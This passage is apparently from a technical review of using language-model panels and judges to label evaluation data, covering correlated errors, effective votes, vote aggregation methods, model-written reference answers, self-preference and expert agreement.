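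The popularity of the wrong answer matters at least as much. With the same correlation, all three models give the same wrong answer on 0.1% of questions if s is 0.2 and on 8.9% if s is 0.9. A majority label is wrong more often than this because only two of the three models need to give the same wrong answer. Under the same assumptions, about 13.5% of questions would get a wrong majority label if s were 0.6 and the correlation 0.4.

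Liu's results depend on the type of question in the same way. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0% of AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options. The formula predicts 41% for MMLU-Pro, which is far too high, because it assumes one popular wrong answer per question and that test has several. A version that allows for several predicts 15.5%. Both versions need a labelled sample, because an evaluator must know the correct answers to calculate accuracy and error correlation. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough.

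Liu inspected the six GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong. Two of the panel's answers were correct but in a different format from the official answer. On another question, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole where the official answer was per gram. Models seldom make mistakes like these when they can see the four answer options, so the panel may have answered without the options. That would also explain why its majority was right on only 36.9% of GPQA, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63% of the questions in Ding's small check. The GPQA figures are therefore weak evidence about multiple-choice questions.

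### Eleven models sorting text into categories

Researchers who label large text collections usually use a short list of categories rather than open numerical answers. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, from March 2026, tested majority labels on four public datasets of this kind, using 1,000 items from each. The eleven voters were small and medium-sized models available in December 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The table gives the agreement among the models (Krippendorff's alpha) and the F1 scores of the majority label and the best single model, both measured against the datasets' own labels.

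| Task | Agreement | Majority label | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic, 4 categories | 0.902 | 0.874 | 0.913 |
| Film review, positive or negative | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| Type of encyclopedia entry, 14 categories | 0.928 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Purpose of a citation, 3 categories with definitions | 0.681 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| Purpose of a citation, 3 categories without definitions | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.767 |

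The vote came close to the best model every time but never beat it. Using the vote didn't require knowing which model was best, which varied by task. Gemini led on news and citations, Claude on film reviews and GPT-5.1 on encyclopedia entries.

Agreement among the models was nearly as high on news topics as on film reviews, but the majority label was wrong about 13% of the time on news and 5% on reviews. On the news task, the models applied the categories in similar ways that differed from the dataset's, so the models that matched the dataset best ranked low in agreement with the majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of the eleven but came tenth in agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second in accuracy and eighth in agreement. Removing the models that disagreed most often with the majority would therefore have eliminated the most accurate one early.

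### Nine models with about two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of nine models falls short of independence. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main tests they labelled items directly, as voters for a majority label would, although Kohli calls them judges. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

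The *effective number of votes* expresses the result as a number of independent voters. Give each model a 1 on every item it gets wrong and a 0 on the rest. If n models have errors with the same variance v, and every pair has the error correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)φ).

For m independent voters, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

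The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391 on the main dataset, MNLI, so

m = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With this correlation, adding models could never give more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes, and the first five models already give 1.96. That figure hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reordered the labels or raised the temperature. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94, which is consistent with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a single model's wrong answers more alike.

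The panel's majority answer was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items. Kohli estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. The best model clearly beat the panel on the other two sentence datasets (84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%) and on RewardBench, where the models choose the better of two responses (95.5% to 92.7%).

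All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of these, so an evaluator who accepted every unanimous label on this task would get about one in eleven wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than the majority labels on the other items, of which only 63.1% were right.

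Some of these mistakes may be due to ambiguous items rather than to the models. On the 51 items that every model got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, and most of these items divided people strongly. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Human panels did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Kohli estimated the human figures by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100. This comparison favours people because the reference is the human majority label. If most people misread an item in the same way, their reading counts as correct, and the models that read it properly all count as wrong.

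An effective number of two describes how much averaging reduces random variation in the errors, not how accurate the panel is. A majority vote can gain more or less accuracy than this number suggests. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, found only about 2.6 effective votes among 21 judge configurations, yet the panel was more accurate than any single one. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

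Larger panels have the same problem, but choosing the members carefully can help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on the same sentence tasks and found sharply diminishing returns from adding more. Replacing at most two panel members could improve both accuracy and the effective number of votes. The models removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong models had been repeating each other's votes, so a weaker model with different errors was more useful. An evaluator needs labelled items to find such replacements, because only these show which models make the same errors.

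### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

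Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for a panel of the strongest available models, though part of the effect may come from errors in the answer key. An accurate model makes few real mistakes, so these errors account for a larger share of its answers marked wrong, and two accurate models will naturally agree on those questions. Kim and colleagues also studied the use of one model's answers as the reference for grading others.

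Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, where they gave 305 four-option questions to fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, it overstates how often errors are shared.

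Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but voting fails to recover it. The 98.4% is weak evidence for this, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The gap between 84.3% and 98.4% therefore doesn't measure knowledge that a better voting method could recover.

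Evaluators often try to avoid shared errors by choosing models from different companies, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

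p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of items both get wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A moderately more accurate pair of models can therefore share fewer errors than a more varied pair.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, so the results may not apply exactly to written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim in 8.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, cross-family pairs shared slightly more errors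 than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to which models will make different errors. Similarly, Kohli found that the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most correlated.

### Why some studies favour voting and others don't

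Part of the disagreement comes from the form of the answers. Suppose five models are each right 40% of the time, independently. If the answer is a number and the wrong answers never coincide, two correct votes are enough to win, so voting gives the right answer 66% of the time. If the question has only two options, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The right answer then needs three votes and wins only 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single model.

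When four different models give the same answer, it's more likely to be right if the problem has hundreds of possible wrong answers than if the models chose from a short list. Liu's largest gains came on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999. Kohli's models had two or three labels to choose from, and Manrique and colleagues' models had four. But several models often choose the same wrong option for the same reason, and this can happen on open questions too, for example if every model makes the same unstated assumption.

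The studies also differ in what they compare voting with. Liu mainly compares it with repeated samples of one model. Kohli and the Colombian study emphasise the best member of the panel, which is harder to beat. Those two studies and AI-CROWD report every member's accuracy, so readers can also calculate how the vote compares with the average member.

| Test | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
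|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), 9 models | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| News topics, 11 models | 86.3% | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

In all three tests, the vote was more accurate than the average member but not clearly more accurate than the best one. Without any labels, taking the vote is better than picking one model at random. If there is good evidence that one model is clearly the best at the task, its answers alone are probably better labels than the majority's, because weaker models can outvote it when they share a mistake. Kohli found that removing any one of six particular models from a panel of nine made the panel slightly more accurate.

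When the models are about equally strong, using a panel instead of a single model makes little difference to accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible three-model juries from its five best small judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. A panel may still be worth using, because disagreement between models shows which labels need checking, and a single answer can't show that.

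### Weighting the votes

An evaluator who knows how accurate each model is can give the more accurate ones more weight in the vote. If the models err independently on a question with two options, the best weight for a model with accuracy a is the natural logarithm of a/(1 − a). A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five of the second.

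An evaluator without labels doesn't know these accuracies. The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates them from the votes alone:

1. Take the majority answers as provisional labels.
2. Compare each voter with the provisional labels, and estimate how often it gives each answer when each label is correct.
3. Use these estimates to weight the votes, and recalculate how probable each label is.
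4. Repeat the second and third steps until the labels stop changing.

The method assumes that voters err independently given the correct label, so its labels can be badly wrong when models share errors. Suppose three of five models are nearly identical. They win almost every vote, so the provisional labels match their answers and the method rates them as almost perfect. It then gives even less weight to the two models that could have corrected them.

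Kohli compared this method with two others that use the correct answers to set the weights. One weights each model by its accuracy, and the other chooses weights that reduce correlated errors. Kohli tested the methods on items that were not used to set the weights.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
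| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted to reduce correlated errors | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Estimate for independent voters | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene made the labels worse on MNLI and recovered about a tenth of the lost accuracy on AlphaNLI. Weighting by accuracy changed almost nothing, because the nine models were similarly accurate. Correcting for correlation helped on three datasets, recovering about a fifth of the loss on RewardBench, but made the labels 2.5 points worse on AlphaNLI. An evaluator would need labelled data to know which outcome to expect.

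A more flexible approach has produced larger gains. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) adapts the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighbouring magnets influence each other. The adapted model has one parameter for each judge's tendency to vote yes and one for how strongly each pair of judges' votes go together. The pair parameters can differ depending on whether an item's true label is yes or no. The method learns all the parameters from the judges' votes, without true labels.

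This lets the method use patterns that a weighted count can't represent. Suppose that judges split when a summary is bad but nearly always agree when it is good, usually correctly but occasionally all wrong. A unanimous verdict of "bad" is then evidence that the summary is good. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in a case of this kind, weighted voting keeps making errors however many judges are added, even though each judge is better than chance, while the errors of the best possible rule shrink toward zero.

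They tested the method with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on yes-or-no questions about text.

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted votes, assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Gains of 8 to 10 points contradict Kohli's conclusion that better aggregation can't make up for correlated errors, at least as a general rule. However, the two studies used different tasks, and neither tested the other's method. Balasubramanian and colleagues also didn't compare their method with the best single judge, which beat every form of voting on three of Kohli's four datasets. Their method learned from 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task, and its number of pair parameters grows quickly as judges are added, so a small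 evaluation with many judges may not have enough data.

Without making assumptions, no method can tell from votes alone whether models that agree are right or share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues prove this for pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept the first claim and reject the second, their votes are the same whether they are right or wrong. If they accept both claims, they have made an error, and an evaluator can count such contradictions without labels. But this count gives only a minimum number of errors, since models that make consistent mistakes never contradict themselves. Dawid–Skene and the Ising model go beyond this minimum by assuming how votes relate to the truth, and unlabelled votes can't fully test those assumptions.

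*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) describes a case where the whole panel was wrong. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded replies in simulated debates. In one debate, the user argued that the earth is round and the system, which was supposed to argue back, agreed. The human annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, and all six models passed it on all four. Across 4,000 replies, the models' scores were strongly correlated with each other on three of the criteria, but their consensus didn't reliably match the human annotations. Miyaguchi and Johnston also tried a weighted vote that allowed for links between related judges. Allowing for the links only slightly raised the correlation between the judges' estimated accuracy and their agreement with the annotators, for example from 0.22 to 0.29 on quality and from 0.01 to 0.08 on manner.

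## Giving a judge a reference answer written by a model

Votes work best on short answers that a program can count. When the answers are explanations or worked solutions, evaluators more often have one strong model write a reference answer and give that text to a judge. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The reference model answers each question in a separate request that contains no candidate answers. A model that sees a wrong answer may repeat it, as GPT-4 did with the bookstore problem.
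2. The evaluator stores the answers and uses the same ones for every candidate.
3. The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and a rule for what counts as a match.
4. The judge compares the two answers, describes any differences and ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

If a question has a follow-up, the judge needs a reference answer for each. For MT-Bench's two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues put both reference answers in the prompt and told the judge to focus on the second turn.

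Some evaluators avoid a separate request by having the judge write the reference during grading. Under the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark's prompt, reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judge must write its own answer before comparing the two candidates' answers. But those answers are already in the prompt, so the judge's answer isn't independent of them. In the small maths test by Zheng and colleagues, having the judge solve the problem within the judging prompt prevented fewer failures than giving it a separately written reference.

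Prompts also differ in how much authority they give the reference. One common wording states that the reference is always correct. That makes sense if a person has checked it, but otherwise it means the judge is instructed to grade by the reference model's mistakes. A prompt from Lin and colleagues has the judge solve the question itself and compare its result with both the reference and the candidate answer. The judge may then detect a wrong reference, but it may also reject a correct one because of its own mistake.

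### What the comparison step needs

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls the comparison step *answer matching*. A judge without a reference has to decide whether an answer is correct, while a judge with one only has to decide whether the answer means the same thing as the reference in the context of the question. Matching is usually easier, but not always. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, finding a loop in the answer is simple, but deciding whether two large networks have the same structure can be very hard.

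Chandak and colleagues first tested this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They measured each judge's agreement with the program by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance in nearly the same way as Cohen's kappa. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.97 with the reference answer, far above DeepSeek-V3's score without it.

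They then removed the options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, had four models answer in free text, and compared automatic verdicts with human ones. When given the reference answer, the larger recent models agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came close. Judges without the reference did worse. More than 80% of the errors made by the two strongest of these, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were wrong answers marked correct.

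These results apply only to questions that are specific enough to answer without options and have a single correct answer, however it is worded. Two annotators agreed that 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA questions met both conditions. Filtering removed more than half of the data and left a larger share of science and mathematics. Answer matching is also a poor fit for translations, summaries, proofs and code, where good answers can differ greatly. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a candidate could fool the judge by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

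The human graders in this study also used the reference answers, because the questions were too specialised to grade otherwise. The high agreement therefore shows that models compare texts about as well as people do. It can't show what happens when a reference is wrong, since the people and the judge would both have followed it.

Even with a correct reference, graders need a rule for near misses. The human guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) count "December" as incorrect if the reference is "December 20", but accept "December 20, in Paris" as long as the extra detail is right. Without such a rule, a judge and a person can read the same reference differently. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

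| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge rejects** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers, with a kappa of about 0.74 in the table. But the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because the answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. As a result, GPT-4o's proxy score was 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human raters. Neither side was clearly wrong, because the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* would have supported the stricter verdicts. For numerical answers, an evaluator can remove the ambiguity by stating a tolerance. In their solar-cell questions, Han and colleagues allowed an error of 1% for a single measurement and 5% for a median, and gave the judge the rule with each reference answer.

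The benefit of a reference depends on whether it is the only acceptable answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, was 0.645 with neither a reference nor supporting knowledge, 0.852 with the knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage arose because the correct answers in this test repeated it. When the reference was one of many possible good summaries, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

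### Krumdick's test with finance experts

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) tested model-written references directly. For the study, financial analysts wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, with worked answers. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Writing, cleaning and verifying each question with its answer took about an hour.

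They added the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which came with reference answers by GPT-4. On checking these, they found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent, where "inconsistent" means that the final answer was right but the reasoning was invalid. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |−3 − 3| = 3.

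GPT-4 set up the formula correctly but wrote +3 instead of −3 for the middle term. The terms cancelled, so GPT-4 concluded that the area was zero and the three points lay on a line. A judge that followed this reference would reject every correct answer. Evaluators had used these references since 2023, and Krumdick and colleagues rewrote the faulty ones before their experiment.

Six models, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three human annotators judged each of the 1,200 responses. They could see the corrected reference, and marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the responses. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% with no clear consensus.

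Five of the six models then served as judges, with no reference, with their own reference answer, or with the human reference. In the pairwise test, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect response and had to pick the correct one. It saw each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if it picked a different response the second time. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the human verdicts, separately for questions that the judge had answered correctly as a candidate and questions it had got wrong.

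| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Missed: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

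A judge's own written answer helped on questions it could answer, which fits Lin and colleagues' finding that judges often fail to use what they know until they have written it down. On questions the judge had missed, its own reference never helped in this test. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but the margins of error are about 0.09, so the fall could be due to chance. When the judges graded single responses as correct or incorrect, two of the five did slightly better with their own references on the questions they had missed. The safer conclusion is that, on these questions, a judge's own reference leaves agreement far below the level reached with a human reference.

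This problem doesn't show in averages over all questions. In single-response grading, GPT-4o's overall kappa rose from 0.47 without a reference to 0.52 with its own reference, and four of the five judges improved. But the remaining errors would fall mostly on the harder questions, which a benchmark needs to distinguish strong candidates from one another.

A correct reference mattered more than a strong judge. With human references, the small Qwen model had an overall kappa of 0.63, higher than GPT-4o's with no reference or with one it had written itself. This comparison somewhat favours the human references, because the annotators were told to treat those same references as correct, so they and the judge would have agreed even where a reference was wrong. But that can't explain the whole effect, since the references came from experts and other analysts had verified them.

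The results also show how hard it is to choose a reference model. GPT-4o was the best candidate on the finance questions, where it answered 68.1% correctly and Llama answered 46.3%. On the MT-Bench questions, Llama answered 85.0% correctly and GPT-4o 75.0%. An evaluator who chose GPT-4o because of its finance score would have had wrong references for about a quarter of the MT-Bench questions, and might have marked Llama down for correct answers. By December 2026, all these models were well behind the best. A newer reference model would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but evaluators also write harder questions for newer candidates.

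### Checking an answer instead of writing one

Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, to find out why human references worked so well. The kappa values cover all five judges.

| Reference answer | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and judged correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
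| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to make it wrong | 0.21 |

The checked GPT-4o answers gave about two thirds of the improvement that human-written ones did, with overlapping margins of error. So a human reference helps mostly because it is correct, and it matters little who wrote it. An irrelevant reference made no clear difference, but a plausible wrong one was much worse than none because it led judges to reject correct answers, although GPT-4o sometimes identified the error and disregarded the reference.

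This makes it practical for experts to check answers instead of writing them. An expert can follow the steps of a worked solution, stop at the first mistake, and write a new answer only if the solution is wrong. GPT-4o got roughly 140 of the 200 questions right, so experts would have had to replace about 60 answers instead of writing 200. They would still have had to read all 200, because a wrong answer like the triangle solution gives no sign that it is wrong.

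People can also make errors when they check a model's answers. Three annotators who had a reference gave a unanimous verdict on only about half of the responses, so one reader's approval of a model's answer without a reference is weaker evidence than this experiment had. The comparison also covers only questions that GPT-4o could answer, so it doesn't show how reliably experts would catch its mistakes on the others. Experts also make small mistakes of their own. A published example from the finance set divides 183,160,000 by 550,750,000 and gives 33.24% instead of 33.26%, though this error is harmless because the answer is then rounded to 33%.

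### When the judge grades its own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own responses. It is a particular risk when the same model writes both the reference and a candidate answer, because both may contain the same mistake, which the judge will count as a match.

Krumdick and colleagues measured this bias by comparing each judge's errors on its own responses with its errors on other models' responses. On average, judges accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models, whichever kind of reference they had. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own, and they warn that a self-written reference can make the bias worse than no reference at all. A human reference reduced both kinds of error and narrowed the gap.

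Two other studies found little or no self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant sign of it when judges had reference answers, and reports that models could correctly grade questions they had got wrong. Chandak and colleagues found no evidence of it in the three models whose rankings they compared. In at least the second study, the references came from the benchmarks' answer keys and not from the judges, which may explain why the results differ from those of studies that found self-preference. The simplest precaution is to avoid using a model, or a close relative of it, to write references for its own evaluation. Some risk remains, because models from different companies also share many wrong answers.

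### A newer judge with computed answers

The November 2026 solar-cell study by Han and colleagues shows how much a reference still matters to a much stronger judge. Its reference answers were computed from a database, so they could not contain reasoning mistakes by a model or an expert. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5's kappa fell from near-perfect to 0.557, and giving the judge retrieved passages raised it only to 0.576.

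The candidates were six systems built on Qwen3-14B, which differed in how they looked up information. The best system could query the database directly, and 52.6% of its answers were correct. Without a reference, Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%. Opus accepted only 6 to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched text. A precise figure from a database query looks authoritative, and the answer doesn't show whether the query was right.

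Opus did somewhat better when it was given the queries and their results. It then detected that some queries computed a mean instead of a median, or used a filter that mixed two kinds of material. It still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the correct ones. As in the overall scores, these errors nearly cancelled out, and the accuracy it reported was 52.2%. When given the computed answer, it accepted only 0.8% of the wrong answers.

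Reference answers helped even where the task looked simple. When the question asked for one figure from one paper, Opus accepted 35.0% of wrong answers without a reference and 30.0% with passages. A paper usually reports several devices, including control versions and less successful designs, so an efficiency of 16.5% may be a real figure for the wrong device. On questions about trends and comparisons between materials, the kappa for its verdicts was at most 0.09 without a reference, which is close to chance, and at least 0.90 with one.

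Without references, the smaller judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, both gave the top rank to the system that looked nothing up. Only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct, but the judges accepted 67.9% and 91.3% of its errors. Even with the computed answers, their kappas were 0.673 and 0.621, well below the near-perfect matching that Chandak and colleagues found for small Qwen3 models on mathematics. Applying a tolerance to figures in several sentences of prose is evidently harder than comparing two short mathematical answers.

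Han and colleagues didn't test references written by a model, but if an evaluator had used the best system's answers as references, 47% would have been wrong. Computed answers can also be wrong if the data behind them are wrong. Six of the 755 answers depended on efficiency records that looked suspicious, probably because some devices had been measured under indoor light. Removing those questions hardly changed the results.

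### How lenient judges are without a reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found a similar weakness on open-ended responses in three languages. They first tested what the judge models knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to credit incorrect answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of their verdicts, though that was the most extreme result and not a typical one. A comparison with a sample of human verdicts showed that the changes were generally improvements. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge with references on a sample before using it without them.

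Judges that give numerical ratings show the same leniency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale and often changed when the judge rated the same response again. The paper's explanation is that most responses look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

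But a judge without a reference can also be too strict. In the solar-cell study, Opus rejected correct answers, apparently because it couldn't confirm them, far more often than it accepted wrong ones. So an evaluator can't correct for the missing reference by assuming every judge is too lenient and subtracting a few points.

### How far experts agree with one another

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree among themselves. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) measured both for professional questions in finance and law. Instead of a single reference answer, each question has 10 to 30 criteria written by an expert, such as whether the response cites the right rule, and a grader decides whether the response meets each one. For 101 tasks, two experts and three judge models graded responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

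| Grader | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Second expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

Two of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Agreement between experts on this task reached a kappa of only 0.6, which would look poor for a judge comparing numbers. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as their judge because it agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-4.1 did and was cheaper.

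A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even though evaluators often call the agreement between experts a human ceiling. Suppose half of the criteria are met, and two experts independently misjudge a random 15% of all the criteria. The experts then agree with each other on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the criteria, for a kappa of 0.49. A perfect judge would agree with each expert 85% of the time, for a kappa of 0.70. A judge that shared the experts' biases could get the same figures, so a score above the ceiling doesn't show that the judge is better than the experts.

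The level of human agreement also depends on the reference. In *Beyond Case Law*, two raters with the official answer and the relevant legal documents agreed with a kappa of 0.88, although the task didn't require them to be legal specialists. Essay graders with more freedom can differ widely. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes one answer from a Thai bar exam that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The first examiner gave it a 1 because it didn't cite the decisive legal provision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. At least two of the models noticed the missing citation but still gave the answer a middling score. The models' close agreement doesn't settle how serious the omission was, which is what the examiners disagreed about.

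Results from one task are therefore a poor guide to results on another. Bavaresco (2025) found that agreement between models and people varied with the property they were judging, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a model had written the text. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, the best judge agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.746 when its prompt included a reference. But a plain prompt did nearly as well, and adding step-by-step reasoning to the reference prompt gave worse results than either. Teaching tasks usually allow many good responses, so it isn't surprising that one reference answer adds little.

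Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity*. They argue that raw agreement, the measure usually reported, overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

### Why high agreement may not show valid judging

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that even a chance-corrected agreement figure can be misleading. For a judge to be valid, they say, its verdict must stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being judged (*invariance*) and must change after a small edit that does (*sensitivity*). Most tests of judges measure only invariance, for example by checking whether longer answers get higher scores. A judge that always returned the same verdict would pass every such test.

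The experiment tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go further than the evidence allows. For example, if a claim says that a method may improve predictions in one river basin, changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" widens its scope, and deleting "may" makes it more certain. Changes to formatting or word order should make no difference. Three people labelled 478 edited claims without knowing which version was the original, and the experiment used only edits whose intended effect the majority confirmed. It also dropped two kinds of edit that made sentences longer, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether these edits changed the meaning.

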